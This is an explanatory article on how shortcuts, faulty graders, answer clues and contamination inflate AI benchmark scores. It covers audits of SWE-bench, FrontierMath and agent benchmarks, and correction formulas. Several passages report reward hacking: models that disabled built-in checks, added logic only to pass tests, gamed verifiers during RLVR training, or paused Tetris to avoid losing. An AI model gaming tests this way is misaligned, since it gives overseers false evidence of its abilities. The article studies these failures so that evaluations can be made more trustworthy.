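# How shortcuts distort the scores of AI reasoning benchmarks, and how to measure and prevent it

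## What a benchmark score claims and how a shortcut defeats it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Reasoning benchmarks consist of problems in fields such as mathematics, science and programming. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and readers take a higher score to mean that the model reasons better. The problems are only a sample of the skill readers care about, called the intended capability, and a system can sometimes earn credit without it. For example, its training data may have included the answers, or the program that checks the answers may accept wrong ones. A shortcut is any way of earning credit without using the intended capability. Shortcuts can cause a weaker system to score higher than a stronger one.

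### From a task to a score

GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, is a simple example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short answers to word problems) and a metric (an exact match with the stored answer). Software called the harness sends each problem to the system and collects the output. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the output earns credit. For GSM8K, a program gives 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average over all problems. The program doesn't check any working that comes before the final answer. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring.

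An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as files, a terminal or a browser, which makes it more complicated to test. The harness has to supply the tools and a working environment, and the grader often inspects what the agent left behind. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The trace, meaning the record of everything the agent wrote and did, may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that a test of an agent evaluates the model and its harness together, so the score applies to the combination. Because outputs vary from one run to the next, evaluators usually run each task several times.

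### The condition behind the inference

Solving 80% of a benchmark's problems does not by itself show that a model is good at mathematics. That conclusion needs a further argument. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago with traits like personality, which nobody can observe directly, and they called the property at stake construct validity. For AI benchmarks, Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems, but are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Just over half of the articles they reviewed (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name implies.

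Shortcuts mainly threaten one part of construct validity, the requirement that a system need the intended capability to earn credit. If a system can pass without the capability, a pass is no longer evidence of it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in what it calls task validity, under which a task is solvable "if and only if" the agent has the target capability. The "only if" makes the capability necessary, while the "if" rules out tasks that a broken tool or missing file makes impossible even for capable agents. The paper also requires outcome validity, which means that a positive result from the grader indicates success at the task.

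Their audit of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, shows how badly the condition can fail. Some of τ-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and a good agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returned nothing also got credit for those tasks. It scored 38%, even though it could not look up a booking or read a ticket rule, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of its day, scored 35%.

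In agent tests, the flaw can lie outside both the questions and the metric. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "protocol validity", where the protocol is the whole measuring process: the environment, the information that reaches the agent, the scoring, and the evidence that the agent earned its credit in the intended way. A score supports a claim about capability only if the agent needs that capability to succeed under the protocol. The paper treats every available action that can raise the score as part of the effective task, whatever the instructions were. For example, an agent repairing a program would ordinarily read files, but if one of them contains the reference repair, reading files turns a test of debugging into a test of searching. NIST, the US standards agency, states a similar requirement for tasks and scoring functions,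 and considers it hardest to meet for agents because they can run code, which opens many unplanned routes to a solution.

### Errors, alternatives, shortcuts and manipulation

People often confuse four things that need separate names. Suppose a teacher sets a quadratic equation to test algebra. If a student drops a minus sign, gets the wrong roots and loses the mark, the student has made an honest error and the score is correct.

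A student who completes the square where the answer sheet uses the quadratic formula has used a valid method and should get the mark. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which studies correct answers that lack a proper derivation, treats as legitimate any method that experts in the field would accept, of which the reference solution is only one. Whether a technique is a shortcut depends on its role in the solution. Trying out candidate roots is fine where trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility, but it is a shortcut where the problem calls for a derivation and the solver stops at the first number that fits.

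The line can be hard to draw in practice. Anthropic's guide mentions that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Anthropic considers this a better solution that the test was too rigid to credit. But if the task was meant to test whether a model applies the policy as the airline intended, the failing grade was correct. Without a clear statement of what the task was meant to test, the trace can't show which view is right.

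Some shortcuts involve no strategy. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's article, reports that a newer model had started limiting the number of rows its database queries returned. This is harmless and often sensible, but in this test it happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After an engineer repaired the harness, much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared. The empty-handed airline agent is an even clearer case, because the fault lay entirely with the test.

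A system can also deliberately manipulate the grader, working on the scoring instead of the task. NIST's examples from coding benchmarks include models that switched off built-in checks or added logic that served only to pass the tests. Calling such behaviour deliberate requires evidence from the trace, because a lucky habit and a plan can produce the same score. The distinction hardly matters for the measurement, since both raise the score by the same mechanism, but it matters for repairing the benchmark and for predicting how the system will behave outside the test. For repairs, Shao and colleagues recommend stronger isolation or a redesigned task generator when the agent builds its own way around the task, and direct checks on the scoring path when the grader gives undeserved credit without being manipulated.

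### Shortcut learning and reward hacking

Two research traditions have studied these failures, mostly separately. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brings together the older evidence on trained classifiers. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

Their toy experiment shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the position and ignored the shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked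 on the original layout, as the moons were smaller. More test pictures in that layout would not have exposed the problem, since shape, position and pixel count all give the same answers on them. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

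Reward hacking means raising a measured score or reward by a route the designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that score well. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as the form shortcut learning takes when a reward drives the training, and cite a program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to developers being unable to write down everything they want, so that they must train on a simpler stand-in. Strong optimisation then finds the places where the stand-in differs from the real aim. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of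 373 studies, treats benchmark validity and reward hacking as related problems of measuring by proxy, but does not claim that a single cause explains both. That caution seems right, because a pneumonia classifier and a tampering agent are very different systems.

A training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has brought the two traditions together. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes RLVR as training in which a program checks each answer and returns the reward, and credits it with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. Benchmarks use the same kind of program to grade answers, so a weakness that would only distort a benchmark score becomes, in training, something the model can learn to exploit.

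*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives the example of a model that must decide whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm that, because tests cannot prove that a program has no faults. The model is therefore rewarded for answering "correct" on every faulty program whose fault the tests miss. Similarly, in mathematics, as Wang and colleagues observe, a reward for the final answer ignores the steps that led there, so a guess with invented working can receive the same reward as a sound derivation.

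### What a shortcut does to the number

A little algebra shows how much damage to expect. Let *p* be the chance that a system solves a task as intended, and let *h* be the chance that a task it has not solved in that way passes anyway through a shortcut. Assume for now that the grader passes everything the system solves properly. Then the score *S* is

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

The first term is earned credit and the second is credit without the capability. Take two systems:

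| | *p* | *h* | Credit from shortcuts, (1 − *p*)*h* | Score *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| System B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 58% |

Out of 100 tasks, B solves 40 and gets credit for 18 of the 60 it fails to solve, so it scores 58. That puts it eight points ahead of A, although it solves ten fewer tasks. B would tie with A if *h*, the share of its unsolved tasks that get credit, were about 17%.

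Shortcuts supply 31% of B's credit (18 points out of 58), which is within the range found in real systems. Ren and colleagues calibrated an automatic judge against expert labels, and it classed between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers as shortcuts of this kind. These percentages are shares of credited answers, so they are not interchangeable with *h*, which is a share of unsolved tasks.

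If a system copies the answer to a problem it could have solved, that answer counts toward the second term, and *p* understates the system's ability. A fairer comparison reruns the same tasks with the shortcut closed. Score inflation is the reported score minus the score from this rerun. It can be smaller than (1 − *p*)*h* because the system may solve some of the problems whose answers it had copied.

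If *h* is the same for every system, the ranking stays correct but the gaps shrink, because a common *h* multiplies every difference by (1 − *h*). With *h* at 0.30 for both systems, A scores 65% and B 58%, so the gap falls from ten points to seven. If *h* differs between systems, whether the ranking stays correct depends on the size of *h* relative to the gap, and gaps at the top of a leaderboard are small. If one system truly solves 80% of the tasks with an *h* of 0, a system that truly solves 79% needs an *h* of only 0.05 to score higher. Ulurmak and Kurban advise caution about small differences on benchmarks where the leading systems have similar scores, partly because of contamination and incidental differences in procedure. Error bars do not account for shortcuts, because they describe random variation and a shortcut is a bias. Adding more tasks of the same kind narrows the error bars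 but leaves the bias in place.

Shortcuts are more likely to distort trends over time than rankings within one generation of models. If three successive models all have *p* = 0.40 while *h* rises from 0 to 0.15 to 0.30, their scores are 40%, 49% and 58%, and a chart shows steady progress where there was none. Some evidence suggests that *h* does change over time. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), a study of tasks in which a model must state a general rule, found shortcut behaviour in models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5, and none in models trained without it, such as GPT-4.5. A chart that includes both kinds of model compares systems with different values of *h*. The usual response when tests become too easy is to move to harder ones, but this may make the distortion worse. Ren and colleagues found shortcut solutions to 2.2% of common problems and to 37.4% of those from Humanity's Last Exam,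 a set of very difficult expert questions.

A safety threshold depends on the absolute level of the score. Suppose a developer promises extra protections for any model that scores above 50% on a test of some dangerous skill. If *h* is 0.30, a model crosses that threshold once it solves about 29% of the tasks as intended. This happens even if *h* is the same for every system, though evaluators who know its value can correct for it by raising the threshold to 65%. On a test of dangerous skills, the inflated score causes false alarms, which at least err on the side of caution. On a test that a model must pass to count as safe, the same inflation lets through a model that should have failed.

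A shortcut is arguably sometimes a real skill. NIST lists models that searched the internet for published walkthroughs of hacking exercises, and real attackers can search the internet too. Evaluators could reasonably decide that the test should measure this skill, but the score would then support only the claim that the model can complete exercises whose solutions are online. It would be poor evidence of whether the model can hack a target that has no published walkthrough.

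## Graders that accept wrong work or reject right work

A grader can pass wrong work, which is one way a system gets credit it didn't earn. It can also fail correct work, an error that the comparison of systems A and B left out. Medical tests make the same two kinds of error, and epidemiologists have long known how to correct for them when estimating how common a disease is.

### Two error rates and a correction

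Let *a* be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong work that the grader passes, and *b* the false-reject rate, the share of correct work that it fails. Let *q* be the true rate, the share of tasks the system gets right. The grader passes a share 1 − *b* of the correct answers and a share *a* of the wrong ones, so

observed pass rate = *q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

The right-hand side multiplies out to *a* + *q*(1 − *a* − *b*), and solving for *q* gives the correction:

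*q* = (observed − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.10 and a system passes 60% of the tasks. Then *q* is 0.55/0.85, or about 65%. Out of 100 tasks, the system solved about 65. The grader rejected six or seven of those and accepted about two that the system hadn't solved. An honest system that solves every task scores 90% on this benchmark, and one that solves none scores 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to benchmarks that use a language model as the grader. They also show that the raw score is too high when *q* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and too low when *q* is above it, so the same grader can overstate a weak model's score and understate a strong one's. The two errors cancel when *q* equals this value, which is one third in the example and 75% in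 their main illustration, where *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1.

Evaluators estimate *a* and *b* by having people grade a sample of answers that the grader has also graded, so both estimates are uncertain. If people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the example above, the corrected 65% has a margin of error of about five points either side under the variance formula that Lee and colleagues derive, however many tasks the benchmark contains. They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models of similar strength. None of the seven judges examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat simply using the same human labels to grade the models directly. On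 AlpacaEval, another comparison benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, 1 − *a* − *b*, measures how well the grader separates correct work from wrong work. If it is zero, the grader passes both at the same rate, and *q* cannot be recovered. If it is small, slight errors in the estimates of *a* and *b* produce large errors in the estimate of *q*. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this quantity alongside any corrected score, and cites tests in which the accuracy of language-model judges ranged from near chance to around 80%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of transaction agents in commercial use, reports that its judge detected roughly one in five failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could still be high.

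The correction also assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every system under comparison. Suppose system C solves 65% of the tasks and the grader passes 5% of its wrong answers. System D solves 60%, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and the grader passes 20% of them. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers from both (*b* = 0.10), the raw scores are 60% for C and 62% for D. An evaluator who measured the error rates on C and reused them for D would get corrected scores of 65% and 67%, which still put D ahead. Fiedler found that error rates differed between models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam set. With Mistral Large as the judge, the correction's denominator was about 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate of the difference between them with the wrong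 sign.

Shortcuts distort scores most seriously when a system exploits the grader's errors. An evaluator measures *a* on ordinary mistakes and gets 0.05, but a model trained against a similar grader may have learned to make mistakes that pass, so that 40% of its wrong answers get credit. If the model truly solves 40% of the tasks, its observed score is 0.36 from right answers plus 0.24 from wrong ones, or 60%, and the correction again returns 65%. The corrected score is further from the truth than the observed one, and the evaluator can't detect the problem from the 60% score alone. The method of Lee and colleagues can handle a change in the number of wrong answers, but not a change in the kind of mistakes.

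The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the system's own answers from the run that produced the score. Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods, takes the average human grade on this sample and adjusts it using the judge's grades on all the answers. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals stayed reliable across the whole range of judge quality. This approach requires new labels for every model. The sample also has to be random, because Lee and colleagues show that these methods become biased if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the test. And if the human graders also fall for the exploit, the method can't detect it.

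### The typical errors of each kind of grader

| Grader | Wrong work it tends to pass | Correct work it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | Lucky guesses | The same answer in another form, or with extra words |
| Substring match | Replies that list every possibility or negate the right one | Equivalent wording |
| Numeric tolerance | Wrong values inside the margin | Right values with coarser rounding |
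| Unit tests | Code that breaks only on inputs nobody tested | Valid code with different names or structure |
| Language-model judge | Fluent but wrong answers, sometimes empty ones | Correct answers in an unfamiliar form |
| Expert | Mistakes buried in long work | Borderline work, depending on the reviewer |
| Formal proof checker | A proof of a statement that mistranslates the problem | Sound proofs in ordinary mathematical prose |

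String matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer because of its format. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about the answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Looser matching can accept replies that should fail. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, a reply full of irrelevant material could pass substring matching if it contained the right answer.

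Widening a numeric tolerance makes a grader reject fewer right answers (lowering *b*) but accept more wrong ones (raising *a*). If the correct answer is π² (about 9.87), a 1% tolerance also accepts 9.81, the acceleration of gravity. Asking for an exact expression, where the problem has one, avoids this.

Unit tests run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the results. A variant called fuzz testing generates many inputs automatically and compares the code's output with that of a reference program. In KernelBench, a benchmark where models write fast code for graphics processors, the fuzz tests changed the numbers in the inputs but never their shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of submissions and found that these tests overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

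Language-model judges can grade free-text answers, but their errors are hard to predict. For example, WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose stored answer was "N/A".

Experts are the usual standard for checking other graders, but they also need a threshold for accepting work. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes paid experts who spent two days at Harvard reviewing AI-written proofs. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, the same standard mathematics journals use. Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

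Experts may also apply a stricter standard than the benchmark. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged many of them. Those patches are not necessarily all false accepts, because a maintainer can reject a working fix for reasons such as style.

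A formal proof checker is a program such as Lean that verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Barring bugs, it almost never accepts a wrong proof, so *a* is close to zero. The weak point is the translation of the problem into that language. If the translation leaves out a condition, the checker can correctly accept a proof of an easier theorem.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

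SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch passes if it succeeds on hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix. OpenAI released this set in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and filtered out those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

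A second audit found that many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The audit found material faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't specify. In one of these, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

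According to OpenAI's text, this audit found tests that "reject functionally correct submissions". *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error, that incorrect solutions could pass flawed tests. The audit's design supports OpenAI's description, because searching problems that a model keeps failing will mostly find tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept incorrect work would be among the problems the model passes, which the audit didn't examine.

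Separate evidence shows that the benchmark also accepts wrong work. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks without a correct patch, and in which such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. OpenAI's audit established the other fault, false rejection. None of these percentages estimates *a* or *b*, which are error rates over submissions rather than tasks.

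The figure of 59.4% applies only to the problems that were reviewed again, and 362 of the benchmark's 500 problems were not. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. Even so, this is more than the 5% to 10% once estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that the projects' maintainers had merged the original fixes. A merged fix is good evidence that the reference solution works, but little evidence that the tests accept other solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If a fair solver failed all 82 problems and solved everything else, it would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9% at the time of the audit, so little room remained for honest improvement.

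### Passing a test that the task does not determine

Some models passed tests that they should have failed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

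Such a pass suggests exposure because the solver must have either guessed the missing detail or seen it before. Suppose a description leaves open twenty equally reasonable names and the tests accept only one. A capable solver that has never seen the fix passes one time in twenty, while one that has memorized it passes nearly every time, so a pass multiplies the odds of exposure by about twenty. An evaluator's initial estimate of a 20% chance of exposure would rise to about 83%.

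A single pass suggests but doesn't prove that the model memorised the fix. The surrounding code may follow a convention that makes one name much likelier than the rest, and a system with many attempts can guess the right name by luck. The model may also remember public release notes instead of the fix itself, as seems to have happened with `edit_only`. Passes on 31 such problems are much harder to explain by luck, and OpenAI found more direct signs of contamination when it probed models from three companies for memorised solutions.

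This also undermines the correction formula, because on these problems *b* is close to 1 for a system that must work from the description and much lower for one that remembers the answer. An overly strict test therefore gives an advantage to systems that have seen the solution, rather than lowering every score by the same amount.

### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other,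 five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

This audit looked for causes of both false rejections and false accepts. Overly strict tests cause false rejections, as do descriptions that omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. Tests with low coverage cause false accepts, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agent-assisted review, the largest difference between the two. It seems easier to notice that a test demands too much than that it omits something.

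The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. Excluding the low-coverage tasks, the two reviews found faults that should mostly fail correct work in about 23% to 25% of the benchmark. A solver that failed all of those tasks would score at most 75% to 77%. Either some of the "broken" tasks are passable after all, or the leading models met unstated requirements. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

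Exact comparison still misgrades answers when the answer key is wrong, as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression, and gets one point or none. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure was higher after human review, and the corrected version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

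If a stored answer is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers and accepts any that repeat the author's mistake. The corrections in FrontierMath v2 raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on backlist, an aggregator that reproduces Epoch's posts. This suggests that most of the errors had caused correct answers to be rejected, and had lowered the leading models' scores by similar amounts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the new version as showing a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. But correcting the benchmark can raise a model's score without any change in the model, so claims of progress need scores from the same version.

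### A checklist for agent benchmarks

These audits came after the benchmarks were in wide use. Zhu and colleagues wrote their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such faults earlier. Its section on outcome validity covers whether a pass means that the agent did the task, with separate questions for each kind of grader. For unit tests, the questions are whether people have verified the tests and whether a measure such as code coverage supports them. For a language-model judge, the checklist calls for evidence of accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people. For a grader that inspects the final state of a database or website, the questions are whether it recognises every acceptable end state and detects damage elsewhere.

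When they applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, seven failed on outcome validity and seven on task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The size of the resulting errors varied widely:

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Credit for doing nothing or for listing every answer | Up to 40% too high |
| KernelBench | Fuzz tests that miss shapes and memory layouts | About 31 points too high |
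| WebArena | Loose matching and an unchecked judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Live websites that changed after release | 28 points too low |

The 40% for τ-bench is the score an agent with no relevant skill could get, and a real agent's score contains that much unearned credit only if it behaves the same way. The OSWorld figure, by contrast, comes from a real agent, whose score was lower because website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks. So false rejections can increase over time even if nobody edits the benchmark.

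The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one class of attack, its grader looked for a trace of the attempt instead of evidence that the attack had worked, which overstated performance by 32.5%. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026), a paper on agents that try to improve published machine-learning results, describes how its design meets the checklist's criteria. A separate agent computes every score on data that the working agent can't reach, and an auditing agent, which the researchers validated against human judgment, checks for gaming. The paper lists the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

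The checklist recommends including an automatic solver that completes each task correctly, to show that the task is possible. Such a solver would not have caught the worst faults in SWE-bench Verified. The developers' own fix passes the test that requires `get_annotation`, because the test came from that fix. To find a test that rejects other valid solutions, an auditor needs correct solutions written by people who have seen only the task description.

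## Clues, guesses and leaked answers in fixed questions

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can give credit to a system that lacks the capability the test is meant to measure. The answer options may contain clues, the system may guess correctly, or the answer may have appeared in its training data. Multiple-choice tests are especially vulnerable because the correct answer is always among the options.

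### Answering without the question

Evaluators use a partial-input baseline to look for clues. They hide part of each question and measure how well a system does with the rest. If the hidden part is necessary, the score should fall to the level of guessing.

An early use was in natural language inference, where a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues tested models that saw only the hypothesis. The right label depends on both sentences, yet these models often beat the baseline because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their wording. For example, they tended to use negations in contradictions.

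In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) adapted the idea to language models by giving them the answer options without the question. They compared the results with a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer. If option C is right a third of the time on a four-option test, always choosing C scores 33%, so the 25% expected from random guessing would be too low a baseline.

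In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On unseen items from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it scored 41%, while guessing gives 10%. Without this training it scored 23%, so the options contain more clues than the model uses by default.

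Attempts to remove the clues have had mixed results. People could solve much of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by picking the odd one out of four options. A later version has only two options per question, but the trained model still answered 83% correctly. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but the trained model scored higher on it (93%) than on the original (87%).

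High choices-only accuracy shows that the options contain clues, but not that models rely on them when they can see the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options and studied their written reasoning. Some of that reasoning was plainly a shortcut. One hidden question asked which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options (a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) and chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this shortcut stopped working.

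More often, the models used skills the test was meant to measure, such as recalling facts about the options, or tried to work out the missing question and answer it. On ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below, the reconstructed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. The written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers treat it as soft evidence.

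*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and also fail to reconstruct the question. Adding the second condition reduced the share of suspect questions in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Removing the suspect questions from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged, and the models were no more accurate on those questions than on the rest. A high choices-only score is therefore a useful warning that a benchmark may have shortcuts, but it is a poor estimate of how much they inflate scores.

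### Taking the options away

The direct remedy is to remove the options and have the system write its own answer. Free text is harder to grade, so Chandak and colleagues use a method they call answer matching. They give a language-model judge the stored answer and ask only whether the response matches it, which is easier than deciding whether the response is correct without that answer.

The test used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check reliably. Scott's π measured agreement with the program's verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without the stored solution and 0.98 when it matched them against it. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple-choice results on the same problems reached 0.26, and in 85% of their errors, the model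 passed a problem it could not solve when it had to write its own answer.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, and some models changed places in the ranking. Clues in the options explain only part of such a fall, because recognising a right answer is a real ability and is easier than producing one.

The conversion also has drawbacks. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options ("Which of the following..."). When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions with a single clear answer, they lost more than half of those they examined, and the remaining set had a larger share of science and technology questions. They did not test whether a system could gain undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

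### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a system knows the answers to a share *q* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With *k* options, a share 1/*k* of the guesses succeed, so its accuracy *A* is

*A* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*

Solving for *q* gives the chance-corrected score:

*q* = (*A* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A system that scores 40% on four-option questions has a corrected score of 0.15/0.75, or 20%. Out of 100 questions, it answers 20 without guessing and guesses on the other 80, getting 20 of those right. The formula is the previous section's correction for grader errors, with a false-accept rate of 1/*k* and a false-reject rate of zero.

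The correction makes tests with different numbers of options comparable. Applied to the choices-only results of Chandak and colleagues, it gives:

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (images also hidden) | 10 | 51% | 46% |

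MMLU-Pro increased the number of options per question from MMLU's four to ten, using a language model to write the additional wrong answers. This made blind guessing less likely to succeed, but the corrected choices-only score rose from 19% to 34%. The new wrong answers seem easier to tell apart from the right ones.

The formula fails when guesses aren't blind. Suppose a system knows 20 answers out of 100 and can rule out two of the four options on all the others. On average, it then gets 40 of the remaining 80 right and scores 60%, which the formula corrects to about 47% instead of 20%. Whether 47% is too high depends on what the score is meant to measure. Ruling out wrong options takes some knowledge, but a system that can do only that could not have answered the question without seeing the options.

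Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measure how much of a model's score comes from eliminating wrong options. They pool the options from several questions about the same passage and ask the model to assign an answer to each question. A model that recognises the right answer can still find it, but one that relied on rejecting three weak alternatives must now also rule out plausible answers to the other questions. For five questions with four options each, the chance of guessing every answer correctly falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

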